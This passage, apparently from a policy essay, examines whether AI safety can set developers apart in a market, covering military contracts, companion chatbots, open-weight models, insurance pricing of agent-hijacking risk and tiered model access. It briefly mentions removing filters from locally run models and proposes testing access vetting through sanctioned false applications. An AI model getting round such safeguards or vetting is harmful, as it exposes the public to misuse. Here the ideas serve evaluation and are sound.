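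If Lin was right, the supply chain label is better evidence of politics than of what the Pentagon wants to buy. Later remarks by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, are more informative. He complained on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing a battlefield, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions go well beyond the two bans in the court record, so the two sides may not have agreed on what the terms prohibited.

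All four developers that dropped their military bans went on to form defence partnerships, so they have not stayed differentiated in this market. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that even Anthropic's remaining limits allow AI to help choose targets if a human makes the final decision. Anthropic therefore competes with its rivals for much of the same work and differs from them over a few uses. Buyers' demand cannot explain why it has kept that difference at a real cost.

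### Companion chatbots

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions for adults so that it could act more like a friend and write erotic content. The Decision Lab's *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator*, an opinion piece, treats this as a sign that executives expect looser rules to bring in business, and names xAI as a company that had already moved in that direction. This was only an announcement, but it shows a large general-purpose developer planning to enter a more permissive rival's segment.

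Estimates of the size of the companionship segment depend on how researchers ask. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta ran a choice experiment with 1,989 Americans covering five uses of chatbots, including friendship and romance. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least, and making the service free raised interest less for relationships than for practical tasks. Respondents rated other people's interest above their own, so they may have understated their own out of embarrassment. In Zou's survey, between 28% and 38% of each age group used an assistant for companionship.

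Buyers will demand protection only from harms they recognise and want to avoid, so it is not enough to distinguish harms to buyers from harms to strangers. A chatbot that makes a lonely person more isolated harms its own user, who may enjoy the conversations and keep paying. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that the science is still developing but that companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming safety. It also calls for legislation to close the gap between what companies know and what the public knows.

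A useful experiment would give randomly chosen adults either a strict or a relaxed AI companion for six months, then compare the two groups' subscription rates, sleep, friendships and mood. If the relaxed version kept more subscribers but left them worse off, competition for customers would push developers towards the more harmful design. The researchers would have to exclude people at obvious risk, so the results would probably understate the harm.

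### Models that customers control

An open-weight model appeals to both careful and reckless customers because they can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they are doing. A hospital can use it without patients' records leaving the building, and someone planning an attack can remove the filters.

Popularity is therefore weak evidence about whether buyers want weaker safeguards. They may want privacy, a low price, fewer refusals or a model that the supplier can't change. To separate these motives, a researcher could offer companies one model in three forms at varying prices. The first would run on the developer's computers with filters, the second on the developer's computers without filters, and the third on the customer's own computers with filters the customer couldn't remove. Customers who wanted fewer refusals would choose the second, and those who wanted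 privacy would choose the third.

Mistral has said that the institute's index does not suit its way of developing models, which suggests it is content with a separate market segment. But the boundary between the open and closed segments can shift. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives customers of a closed model some of the control over data that used to be a reason to choose an open one. If it works well, developers of open-weight models will have to rely more on price and the freedom to modify a model to attract buyers.

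### Customers who want assurance

Hospitals, banks and other regulated businesses have strong reasons to want safe AI, but mostly to protect themselves and their clients. The retention dispute showed that their demands can conflict with safeguards against misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic courted these customers within a month of each other, so there is little sign that developers are leaving them to a specialist.

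Raters do not necessarily measure what these customers want. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index leaves out data privacy, the subject of two of the three promises that Zou's respondents valued. Artificial Analysis says the index should help decision-makers choose models, and that it started with the harms that industry partners found most concerning. Those harms include help with weapons and attacks, which mostly hurt people other than the buyer, so companies may care about more than their own safety. This is weak evidence, because many of the partners sell AI or security products rather than merely buying them, and naming a concern does not commit them to acting on it.

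Insurers could make harm to buyers easier to price. Suppose a policy covers a company for a $2 million loss if someone hijacks its agent, and the yearly chance of that is 5% with Aspen's agent and 1% with Birch's. The insurer would expect to pay $100,000 a year for an Aspen customer and $20,000 for a Birch customer, so it could offer the Birch customer a yearly premium up to $80,000 lower. The customer would not need to understand injection tests. American insurers already fund crash tests, and they could fund tests of agents too.

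Insurance would do less about misuse. If a stranger used Aspen's model to plan an attack, the victims would have no claim against the school or bank that used the same model for ordinary work. They might sue Aspen, so only Aspen's own insurer would care about Aspen's misuse score. Even that insurer would care only up to the policy's limit, and a pathogen could do far more damage than any policy covers.

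Insurance premiums could show whether safety scores affect which AI models companies buy. If insurers charged similar companies different premiums depending on the model they used, and the companies then switched models, the scores would be influencing buyers through price. A questionnaire asking insurers whether they consider AI safety would be much weaker evidence.

### Two sets of safeguards on one model

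A developer can serve both strict and permissive customers. Anthropic built Fable 5 on the same architecture as its restricted Mythos system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Fable 5, which is for general customers, passes risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic told customers this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to selected security partners, the American government and approved biology researchers. In September Anthropic updated both models, to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

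In Hotelling's model, each shop has one location on the street. Anthropic in effect has two, because customers with legitimate but unusual needs can apply for a less restricted version. It can therefore sell both to a school that wants strict filters and to a virologist who cannot work with them. This weakens the case for niche specialisation. It also makes a permissive product less profitable for a rival, which would attract mainly people who would fail Anthropic's checks or do not want to go through them.

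The arrangement did not satisfy the Pentagon, even though Anthropic had a separate government version of Claude. The two sides disagreed about both what the contract allowed and what the model would refuse.

Raters also have to decide which version to grade. Suppose Aspen's public version scores 90 on misuse and its restricted version scores 40. Reporting only the 90 leaves out the version an attacker would most want, while averaging the two ignores the fact that users of the restricted version, such as virologists, have been vetted. The danger from the restricted version depends on who can get it, so a rater would need to test Aspen's vetting too, perhaps by submitting false applications with Aspen's permission and counting how many succeed.
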